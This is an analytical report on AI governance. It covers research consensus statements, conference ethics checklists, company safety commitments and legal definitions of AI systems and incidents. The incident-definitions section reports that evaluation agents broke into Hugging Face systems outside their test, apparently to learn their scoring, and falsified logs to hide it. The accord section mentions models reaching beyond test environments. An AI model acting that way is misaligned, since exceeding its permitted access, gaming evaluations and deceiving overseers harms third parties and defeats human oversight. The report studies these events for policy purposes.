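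### The Singapore Consensus

AI safety researchers have also written consensus statements, usually on narrower subjects than ethics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out which technical problems researchers should work on. An eight-member planning committee drafted the text from existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI institute. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it in Singapore in April 2025. The organisers revised it over several rounds of comments, aiming to keep the points of broad consensus.

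The 2026 edition used much the same procedure, with a 14-member steering committee. Neither account of the process mentions a vote, a threshold like Asilomar's 90%, or a way for dissenters to attach a statement, so readers can't tell whether a topic is missing because participants thought it unimportant or because they disagreed about it.

The organisers also made agreement easier by excluding AI policy, on which American and Chinese participants would probably have disagreed more. Both editions emphasise "areas of mutual interest", in which competitors lose little by cooperating, and compare these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Farrell and Rabin's analysis suggests that a shared statement is most likely to change behaviour in such areas, because nobody has much reason to break it.

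Contributors to the 2025 edition included staff of government bodies from Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the EU, but nobody from a US federal agency. They also included Chinese academics, but nobody from China's largest technology companies. Several of those companies had people on the 2026 list, as did India's technology ministry. In both years, few contributors came from organisations concerned mainly with fairness or discrimination, so the consensus is largely within the AI safety community. The 2025 contributors took part as individuals, so their agreement didn't commit their employers to anything.

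The vocabulary has been stable so far. The 2026 glossary keeps all 15 terms from 2025 with almost identical definitions and adds "open-weight AI model", one that anyone can download and modify. The agenda changed more. Preparing society for AI failures was a subsection in 2025 and became one of four main areas after a year of growing misuse and malfunctions. The organisers also added a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents. Several of these, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it, are much easier to check than a principle like "fairness".

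The clearest result of the first meeting is that a second one took place. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that they still hoped the consensus would inform research funding, and in their summary they don't credit the 2025 edition with any grant, joint project or law. They also report that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety work. The first edition may still have had an effect, since safety funding might have been even lower without it. Funders could make any effect easier to trace by stating in their calls for proposals which priorities they took from the document.

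### The international dialogues and the safety report

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller meetings, mainly between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first in England in October 2023, and later ones took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants sign a short joint statement. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

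These are more specific than most ethical principles, though people could still argue about how much help with a weapon is too much. Someone who disagrees with a signed statement can decline to sign it, but the public doesn't learn why. Because the organisers invite small groups of people who already take catastrophic risks seriously, their agreement is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

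The dialogues' most visible link to later work is their four conveners, who all sat on the 2026 Singapore steering committee. Three of them had also been on the 2025 planning committee. They may have brought ideas and trust from the dialogues to Singapore, or the organisers there may have invited the best-known people in the field.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, is meant to record the state of the evidence, including where experts disagree. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. Experts nominated by governments and international organisations advised the independent writers, who decided on the content. Because the report makes no policy recommendations, its writers could describe opposing views of a risk without choosing between them. This suits a field with so much uncertainty,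 but it leaves governments to decide which policies to adopt.

Song and colleagues say 33 governments backed the report, while Bengio and colleagues say 29. Support probably didn't fall that much, since the panel for the first edition had nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, which also adds up to 33. Nominating an expert is a weaker commitment than endorsing the findings, so neither figure shows how many governments agree with the report.

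The report clearly influenced the Singapore Consensus, which borrows the report's definition of "AI systems", models its structure on the report's, and links its section on risk assessment to the matching chapter. But Bengio helped to lead both projects, and Sören Mindermann, one of the Singapore writing coordinators, also worked on the report. Adoption by a ministry or company with no such connection would be better evidence that the report's vocabulary is spreading.

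## Records of conduct: what researchers and companies did after adopting common rules

How people act after endorsing a set of principles is better evidence of whether the principles matter than the endorsement itself. AI conferences publish the papers written under their ethics rules, and companies publish safety policies that outsiders can compare with the companies' earlier promises.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

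In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, both good and bad. The organisers gave authors mixed signals, saying in one place that nobody would reject a paper solely because of its statement and in another that they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, though the one in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 ran to 4,337 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the organisers allowed for very theoretical work, and some statements said only "Not applicable". A quarter of the theory papers opted out, compared with 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning, so authors seem to have used the exemption roughly as the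 organisers intended.

Authors agreed much less about what a statement was for. Some discussed only benefits to society, and others only progress in their own technical field. Some considered only impacts that were new or might occur within about six months. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that some confused the requirement with the impact sections of funding applications, which often encourage researchers to stress benefits.

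Authors also used the same words to mean different things. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements and found that 72 (24%) discussed bias or fairness. Some of these authors meant discrimination, while others meant a technical error, such as a skewed estimate of how well an intervention works. One team working on removing noise from images warned that failures could lead to "biases or failures" in later applications but didn't say which kind of bias it meant. Counting all 72 statements as concern about discrimination would therefore overstate how many researchers were worried about it.

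The statements probably changed little research in their first year. Nanayakkara and colleagues think most authors wrote them near the end of a project, and cite a survey of 50 researchers in which most had spent less than two hours on theirs. In the same survey, 16 percent had asked someone outside for help, a modest sign of coordination with other disciplines.

A separate ethics review had clearer effects. Reviewers could flag a paper, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statements or removed problematic datasets. The process affected 11 of the 13 papers, but the conference accepted almost 1,900 papers in total.

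### From statements to checklists

In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors could discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page, which authors could also use for more results.

By 2024 the checklist had 15 questions, including one on social impacts and one on whether the research followed the NeurIPS code of ethics. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before reviewers see them, according to the official template reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025). Authors therefore have to fill in the form, but they can do it without thinking about the questions. *ARA* (2026), a paper on assessing whether research is reproducible, answers "Yes" to the question about the code and justifies this by saying that the authors reviewed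 and followed it. The justification may well be true, but it adds nothing to the answer. The paper's answer about social impacts is more informative because it names possible effects on peer review.

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) complains that long checklists teach researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, provide some evidence for this from the published checklists of EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference. In the main track, 53% of authors didn't say they had discussed the risks of their work. Jinnath and Zhao say that these authors dismissed the risks, but they counted only 223 "no" answers among 1,809 checklists. Most of the 53% presumably answered "not applicable", which could be reasonable for some papers and careless for others.

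Jinnath and Zhao also found that 45% of the "no" answers across the checklist came with at most ten words of explanation, or none. Length is a crude measure, since ten words are sometimes enough. Contradictions are a better sign of carelessness. On 281 checklists (15.5%), authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to one that depended on it. For example, someone might deny having used or created any datasets or software, and then claim to have documented them. (The paper's abstract gives 6%, but the count in the results supports the higher figure.)

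Authors may also have a reason to tick "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study in which papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because better research satisfies more of the questions, but an author who sees the correlation could conclude that ticking "yes" helps a paper get accepted.

Feedback before submission might make checklists more useful. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which authors could have a language model compare their checklist answers with their papers. Authors submitted 234 papers. A later survey drew only 78 responses, all from volunteers. Over 70% of respondents said they would revise their paper or checklist, and 35 described specific changes. The researchers could also get better marks from the assistant by having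 an AI system rewrite the justifications and make things up, so a conference that used such a tool to police authors would partly reward good wording.

### What authors did after reviewers objected

The most direct evidence on researchers' conduct comes from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. They traced 446 of these to later public versions and checked what had changed.

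| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| None that they could see | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

Only 17% of the authors changed the research itself, for example by removing information that identified people or by obtaining consent. In 25 cases, Nishi and colleagues also read all the reviews and replies. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but later dropped those concessions. We would expect this from Farrell and Rabin's analysis of cheap talk, since the next conference's reviewers wouldn't know what the authors had promised.

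The 17% is only a rough measure of how much ethics review matters. Some authors may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons, and the study would have missed any who abandoned a project because of a flag. In six of the 25 cases, the flag needed no response because the authors were already doing what the reviewer wanted. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so authors could reasonably doubt that the field agreed with it.

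Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags and how they responded. An independent ethics reviewer could then reconsider the concern. This seems a good remedy because it would make it harder for authors to abandon a concession, while allowing for the possibility that the first reviewer was wrong. They also suggest reviewing ethics before authors collect their data, when changing a method is still easy.

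Conferences that can punish authors differ in what they require. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) compared the 2026 rules of six computer security conferences. All six can reject a paper for breaking their ethics rules, but only USENIX Security requires authors to describe how they reduced the harms. The same paper could therefore meet one conference's standard and fail another's.

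### The White House commitments of 2023

Companies made their first major joint promises to a government about AI in July 2023, when seven of them agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and publish reports on what their systems could and couldn't do.

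Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They gave a company a point for each "yes" supported by its own public documents up to the end of 2024. For instance, only Google and Inflection got the point for the promise to empower trust and safety teams, which required evidence of a named team with adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

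The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The 17% figure must be closer to the truth, because 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks, so the average couldn't have exceeded 20.8%.

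Two researchers scored every company independently before discussing their differences, and they agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. If their first scores were split between yes and no about as evenly as the final ones, they would have agreed on about half by chance, so Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.5. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments. One company could "protect children" by stopping its model from producing abusive images, and another by monitoring how young children use it. Since two researchers using the same criteria often disagreed about whether a company had kept a promise, the companies probably didn't all interpret the promises the same way either.

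The scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company might guard its weights very well and say nothing about it, partly for security. A company can also score well without doing anything. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of them got the points automatically because they made no models of that kind. The other half still averaged 84%.

The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues didn't score the companies before they signed or include any that hadn't signed. The first seven companies averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues think the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better, which seems a more likely explanation than its two extra months.

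All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to give the US AI safety institute access to their models. This is roughly what the theory of coordination predicts, since companies gain more from advertising a capability than from letting officials look for dangers.

More specific promises at least make failures easier to see. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

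### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a safety framework that stated which risks it considered intolerable, and to do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below an intolerable level.

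Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 that published a policy. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a published policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

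Twelve of the 20 companies published policies as promised, a fairly good rate for a promise without penalties. The Seoul summit could have prompted at most nine of these policies, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before it.

METR first compared those three early policies. All three companies planned to test models during training, before deployment and after deployment, and to try to bring out the models' full abilities in those tests. They also intended to explore oversight by outsiders or boards, and to update their policies as they learned more. METR had proposed this kind of policy in 2023, which may have made it more likely to notice common features, but it published the relevant excerpts so that readers could check the comparison.

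These common elements are mostly procedures, and some are only intentions. A company that tests once during training would count the same as one that tests every week. The comparison is good evidence that companies adopted a common form, but much weaker evidence that they would make the same decision about the same model.

### One finding on three companies' scales

Capability thresholds show how much a common form can leave open. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic uses CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons, and Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework. For biological weapons, the main questions are roughly these:

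| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Could the model help a novice create a known threat? |
| OpenAI, Critical | Could it help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a known or new one without human help? |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Could it significantly help people make known kinds of weapon? |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Could it significantly help people make new kinds of weapon? |
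| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Could it help attackers with low or medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale? |

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold. An outsider can't tell from this where Mythos 5 would fall on the other companies' scales. OpenAI's High level covers help to novices, and Google DeepMind's level covers help to attackers with fewer resources. OpenAI's Critical level looks closest to CB-2, but a model that couldn't help anyone design a new pathogen might still be Critical if it could produce a known one by itself.

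The companies' ratings of cyberattack risk are even harder to compare. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in this area. CB-1 and CB-2 don't cover cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has a level for them, but defines it by how much harm a model would add, while OpenAI's is based on what a model can do without human help. A model could break into well-protected systems by itself and still add little harm if defenders had used it first to find and fix the flaws. An outsider would need results from the same tests on all three companies' models to rank them.

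Thresholds can still affect what a company does internally. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its policy at the time. An outsider could check that Anthropic had followed its own rule, but not whether another company would have acted at the same point.

### Promises under pressure

Keeping a safety promise gets harder when it might mean falling behind a competitor. Anthropic's policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

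This looks like Farrell and Rabin's prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic had also made the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy models if it couldn't keep their risks tolerable. The revision seems to conflict with that promise, but outsiders would struggle to prove a breach because each signatory decides which risks are intolerable.

In July 2026, staff at AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The letter is evidence of what its signatories wanted, but employees can't commit their employers, so it doesn't by itself show that any company changed its conduct.

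On 29 September 2026, leading figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord contains no promise to slow down and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

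It does include a promise to ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the promise followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their own models had reached beyond test environments. Those incidents probably explain it better than the companies' earlier commitments do.

The audits could add a lot, but their standard is ambiguous. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an auditor will assess whether the controls and monitoring are "operating as intended". If one company designs its monitoring to catch every attempt by a model to leave its test environment, and another designs its monitoring to catch only successful attempts, both could pass as long as their systems work as designed. Khlaaf's objection to equating safety with meeting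 intent applies here too.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories didn't choose a common auditor or a single test method, and instead agreed to meet regularly to set standards. In *Schellman CEO*, a November opinion piece, Desai (2026) asked who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance services and could gain from rules about who is qualified, but the question is still fair, because a company that can choose both the auditor and the method has a lot of influence over the result.

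On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows. Business Standard reports that the order gave officials 60 days to propose a definition. In AI safety research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, but an agency following the order could apply nearly the same word to a spam filter. The order will probably get officials to use the term, and may well make it harder for them to understand safety researchers.

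On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report could recommend common audit standards, but the accord does not require companies to wait for them.

### Separating the promise from the law

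A company that published a safety framework after Seoul may have been keeping its promise, preparing for regulation, copying a competitor or responding to bad publicity. The timing doesn't distinguish these explanations very well. The EU gave its AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that the British government published the Seoul commitments, so companies could already expect legal duties.

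We can at least compare the rules in the laws now in force. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on new models at release. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to EU regulators, and they also face fines for violations. They send much of this information to the regulator and don't have to publish all of it.

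The Seoul commitments and California's law differ most in what happens to companies that do nothing. Six Seoul signatories missed the deadline without penalty, while a large developer that failed to publish a framework would be breaking California law. When the companies signed the commitments, Yoshua Bengio told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

California's law doesn't make the frameworks comparable, because each company still sets its own thresholds. It also doesn't stop a company from weakening its policy. After the law took effect, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A company that makes an important change has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can learn about the change and dispute the reasons.

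Competition and publicity can change what companies do without a law or a pledge. Companies would probably have described their models' abilities anyway, and an embarrassing incident gives them a reason to tighten their controls. To find out what a pledge adds, researchers could score the same companies before and after they sign, alongside similar companies that don't sign and aren't subject to the new laws. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did within six months of making a commitment, and say whether they changed anything because of it. These self-reports would be imperfect but more informative than a list of who signed.

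Voluntary commitments may also shape later laws. The framework that California requires closely resembles the one companies promised in Seoul, and several large developers had already written theirs. That probably made the requirement easier to draft and harder for those developers to call impossible. If so, the Seoul commitments influenced even companies that had ignored them, though only after a legislature added a penalty.

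## Case reports: official definitions in standards, laws and diplomacy

A legislature that backs a promise with penalties has to define what the penalties apply to. "AI system" can stay vague in a company's statement of principles, but once the phrase is in a statute, lawyers will ask whether it covers a particular chess program or credit score. Lawmakers have mostly borrowed their definitions from international bodies. Diplomats from rival countries have found it harder to share terms, and some have stopped trying.

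### The ISO and OECD definitions

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published an AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. It defines more than a hundred terms. Later standards build on it, including ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A company that wants a 42001 certificate therefore takes on the definitions too. This is probably a dependable way to spread a glossary, because the certificate gives companies a reason to adopt the definitions whether or not they like them.

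The standard defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have defined. The OECD's 2019 definition also required "human-defined" objectives, but the OECD dropped that requirement in November 2023. Its current definition covers any machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The OECD also added content to its examples of outputs and noted that systems differ in how far they adapt after deployment.

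The change to objectives suits language models. Their developers don't write down what the models should aim for in every situation, and training can produce tendencies that nobody chose. Under the old wording, a company could have claimed that a misbehaving model wasn't an AI system because it wasn't pursuing a human-defined objective. That argument would have been weak, since people chose the training process, but the new wording rules it out.

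### How the OECD's wording spread

The OECD's wording has reached laws on three continents, usually with some changes.

| Law or treaty | OECD version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | 2019 | Describes how a system perceives, models and chooses; leaves out autonomy |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 2023 | Says a system "may" adapt after deployment; the preamble excludes software that only follows rules people wrote |
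| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | 2023 | Almost none |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 | 2023 | Leaves out autonomy and adaptiveness |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | 2023 | Says "engineered or machine-based"; leaves out adaptiveness and the examples of outputs |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 2026 | Close to 2023 | Separately defines AI as the electronic reproduction of human intellectual abilities |

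The word "engineered" in California's law comes from ISO, probably through NIST, whose 2023 framework for managing AI risk combined the ISO and OECD definitions. Japan is an OECD member, but its 2025 AI law doesn't use the OECD's wording and instead describes AI by the human abilities it replaces.

Similar wording hasn't ensured similar application. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's definition of an AI system exclude a traditional chess program that searches through possible moves and scores each position with a formula its programmers wrote. But such a program takes a board position as input and works out a move, which sounds like inferring an output from an input, so a regulator in another country could include it under a nearly identical definition.

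Excluding chess programs matters little, but the guidelines also exclude some uses of logistic regression, a statistical method banks have long used to estimate whether borrowers will repay. Because the AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, lawyers have had to ask whether a bank could avoid the Act's strictest duties by using an older method, even though a refused borrower suffers the same loss either way. The guidelines aren't binding, so courts may decide otherwise.

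The OECD definition passes the first of the four tests, uptake, more convincingly than any glossary of AI terms. To measure how well it does on the second, researchers could give regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Seoul the same 50 programs and calculate how often the regulators agree about which are AI systems.

### The EU–US list

European and American officials tried to agree on many terms at once through the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum the two governments set up in 2021 to coordinate policy. Its *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* first appeared in May 2023 with 65 terms. The second edition, in April 2024, added 13 terms and amended 24.

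The six experts who wrote the second edition wanted terms that were essential to a risk-based approach to AI and useful for transatlantic cooperation. They preferred definitions with an authoritative source, and sometimes combined a US definition with an EU one. Their entry on autonomy, for example, simplifies texts from the US Defense Department and the EU's AI Act. They copied the OECD's definition of "AI system."

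The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council experts also asked outsiders for comments over four weeks in late 2023 and received 34 contributions, which dealt with 41 of the 65 terms. They took the silence about the other 24 terms as evidence of an emerging consensus. This evidence is weak because there were so few contributions and people may have commented only on the terms they cared about most. Silence was also weak evidence for the IPCC's probability words.

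The treatment of unsettled terms probably limited the list's usefulness more. The first edition marked terms as "pending" if they had no fixed definition in the relevant laws or institutional documents. The experts excluded comments on those terms from their analysis, though they later reconsidered the terms themselves. This was a practical way to finish the list on time, but it meant that the list mostly covered terms officials already had some basis for agreeing on and left the terms most likely to cause trouble for later.

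A definition that the EU and US both accept can still conflict with an international standard. A warehouse robot that fetches goods without a supervisor and learns to steer around fallen boxes would count as highly autonomous under the EU–US list, because it works without human intervention and responds to situations nobody programmed. ISO/IEC 22989 reserves "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goals or the setting they are meant to work in without outside control. The robot can do neither, so under ISO's definition it is highly automated but not autonomous. A contract that banned autonomous machines would need to specify which definition it used.

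Neither the AI Act nor California's law cites the EU–US list. The Act's negotiators reached political agreement in December 2023, between the list's two editions, and based their definition of "AI system" on the OECD's. The list takes its definition of training data from the AI Act. Law therefore seems to have influenced the list more than the reverse, although NIST and the Commission still publish the list as a reference.

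The council released the second edition of its list at its sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven, Belgium. It did not hold a seventh in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. In Lewis's account of conventions, people need a reason to expect others to use a definition, and a list from a dormant council gives them little reason. The OECD definition doesn't have this problem, because a permanent organisation supports it and companies must use versions of it to comply with the law.

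### Four definitions of an incident

Governments' definitions of an incident have much less wording in common. In 2024 the OECD defined an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It called an event that only threatens such harm an "AI hazard", the term its monitor also uses. It also defined a "serious AI incident", which requires death or similarly grave harm, and an "AI disaster", which disrupts a whole community or society.

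The AI Act's "serious incident" resembles the OECD's serious category and requires harm to have occurred. California's "critical safety incident" is narrower and applies only to the most advanced models. Three of the four kinds of incident it covers require injury, death, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that risk by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer.

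New York's legislature chose broader wording when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. A "safety incident" could be an event that harmed nobody, as long as it gave evidence of a greater risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended version closely follows California's definition and takes effect in January 2027.

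The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a useful test of these definitions. During an evaluation of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which were outside the test. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation would score them. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The verdicts below assume that nobody was injured and that the damage was far below $1 billion.

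| Definition | Does the breach count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | Probably | Whether a break-in harms property or breaches protected rights |
| EU, serious incident | Doubtful | Whether the damage was serious, or the agents exposed personal data |
| California, critical safety incident | Disputable | Whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and what that shows about risk |
| New York, safety incident (2025 text) | Probably | Whether the breach is evidence of a greater risk of critical harm |
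| New York, as amended | Disputable | Much the same as in California |

If the break-in harmed neither property nor rights, it would still count as a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Someone using those definitions would therefore record it either way, which suits a body that collects statistics.

The EU result is less satisfactory. A company that spends a week investigating a break-in and replacing passwords has suffered a loss, but a court might not call it serious harm to property. If the agents had reached personal data, OpenAI might have had to report a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Lawyers could also dispute whether the Act's duties apply to a model that its developer is still testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed, partly fills the gap by asking companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their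 models within five days.

Under California's law, the outcome depends on the branch about deception. Officials would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, so logs falsified only to fool Hugging Face wouldn't be enough. The deception would also have to fall outside any evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI could say it was running an evaluation, and the state could reply that the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Finally, the deception would have to demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. Even if OpenAI and the state agreed on what the agents did, they could disagree about whether it met any of these three conditions.

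New York's original wording would have made the question much easier. It covered a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this was evidence of increased risk. Hundreds of agents attacking a company that nobody had told them to attack would probably qualify. New York then moved its wording closer to California's, which gave companies one definition to follow in both states but removed this clause.

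The two states also kept different deadlines for reporting incidents. California generally gives a company 15 days after it discovers an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. A company that operates in both will presumably work to whichever deadline is shorter, so the difference is only a nuisance.

Regulators could agree on a form that records the facts each definition depends on: who was hurt, what the damage cost, whether personal data leaked, and whom the system deceived. Each regulator could then apply its own threshold. Forcing all these bodies to use one definition would be a mistake. An emergency office that received every OECD incident would soon stop reading the reports, and the OECD's monitor would be nearly empty if it recorded only events that met California's standard.

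### Parallel glossaries for American and Chinese experts

American and Chinese experts on military AI deliberately kept separate definitions. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run a dialogue on AI in national security with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It is a "Track II" dialogue, which means the participants don't represent their governments. They can therefore discuss sensitive subjects more freely, but their agreements aren't binding.

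In February 2024 the two teams met in Munich and discussed six terms, including lethality, human–machine interaction and autonomous weapons systems. They compared what each government's agencies had published. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams didn't want "the lowest common denominator of a shared definition".

Brookings (2024) published the American glossary that August and linked it to the separate Chinese ones. The teams then moved on to risk terms, and by February 2025 they had defined nine of the 20 proposed. Brookings added nine entries to its glossary the next month and one more in January 2026. The American experts took definitions from government publications where they could, but state that none of their entries is official.

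The term "autonomous weapon" shows why separate definitions can be useful. The American entry uses the Defense Department's wording, which covers a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. China's government described a much narrower category in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. To qualify, a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of circumstances, and teach itself new abilities beyond what people expected.

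Suppose a drone circles over a battlefield and chooses which vehicles to attack, but its operator can call it back at any time. The drone is an autonomous weapon under the American definition but not under the Chinese description, because the operator can stop it. If both governments promised never to use autonomous weapons, and each applied its own definition, the United States would have to ground the drone and China could keep flying it. China has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would restrict it much less under its own description than under the American definition.

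A compromise definition might have hidden this difference until one party accused another of cheating. Parallel glossaries let a negotiator find it beforehand. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want a vocabulary of disagreement to do the same for AI ethics and AI safety.

A comparison could also expose gaps in the American glossary. Its heading "Chain of Decision" lists stages from identifying a target to terminating and resetting the task, but the four terms defined under it are all about finding, identifying or approving targets. None covers stopping an attack, which is one of the things the Chinese paper treats as decisive.

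Some of the largest differences are between American definitions. The glossary defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or liveable environment unusable. For the United States, 20% is about 68 million people, over a million times California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An AI-assisted attack that killed 10,000 people and left most infrastructure working could meet California's definition but fall far short of the glossary's.

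The glossary defines existential risk by applying the same percentages to the whole world. An event that permanently injured 1.6 billion people would qualify even if everyone survived and civilisation recovered. The Forecasting Research Institute's study required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An American diplomat citing the institute's forecast to a Chinese colleague would therefore have to explain which American definition of "existential" it used.

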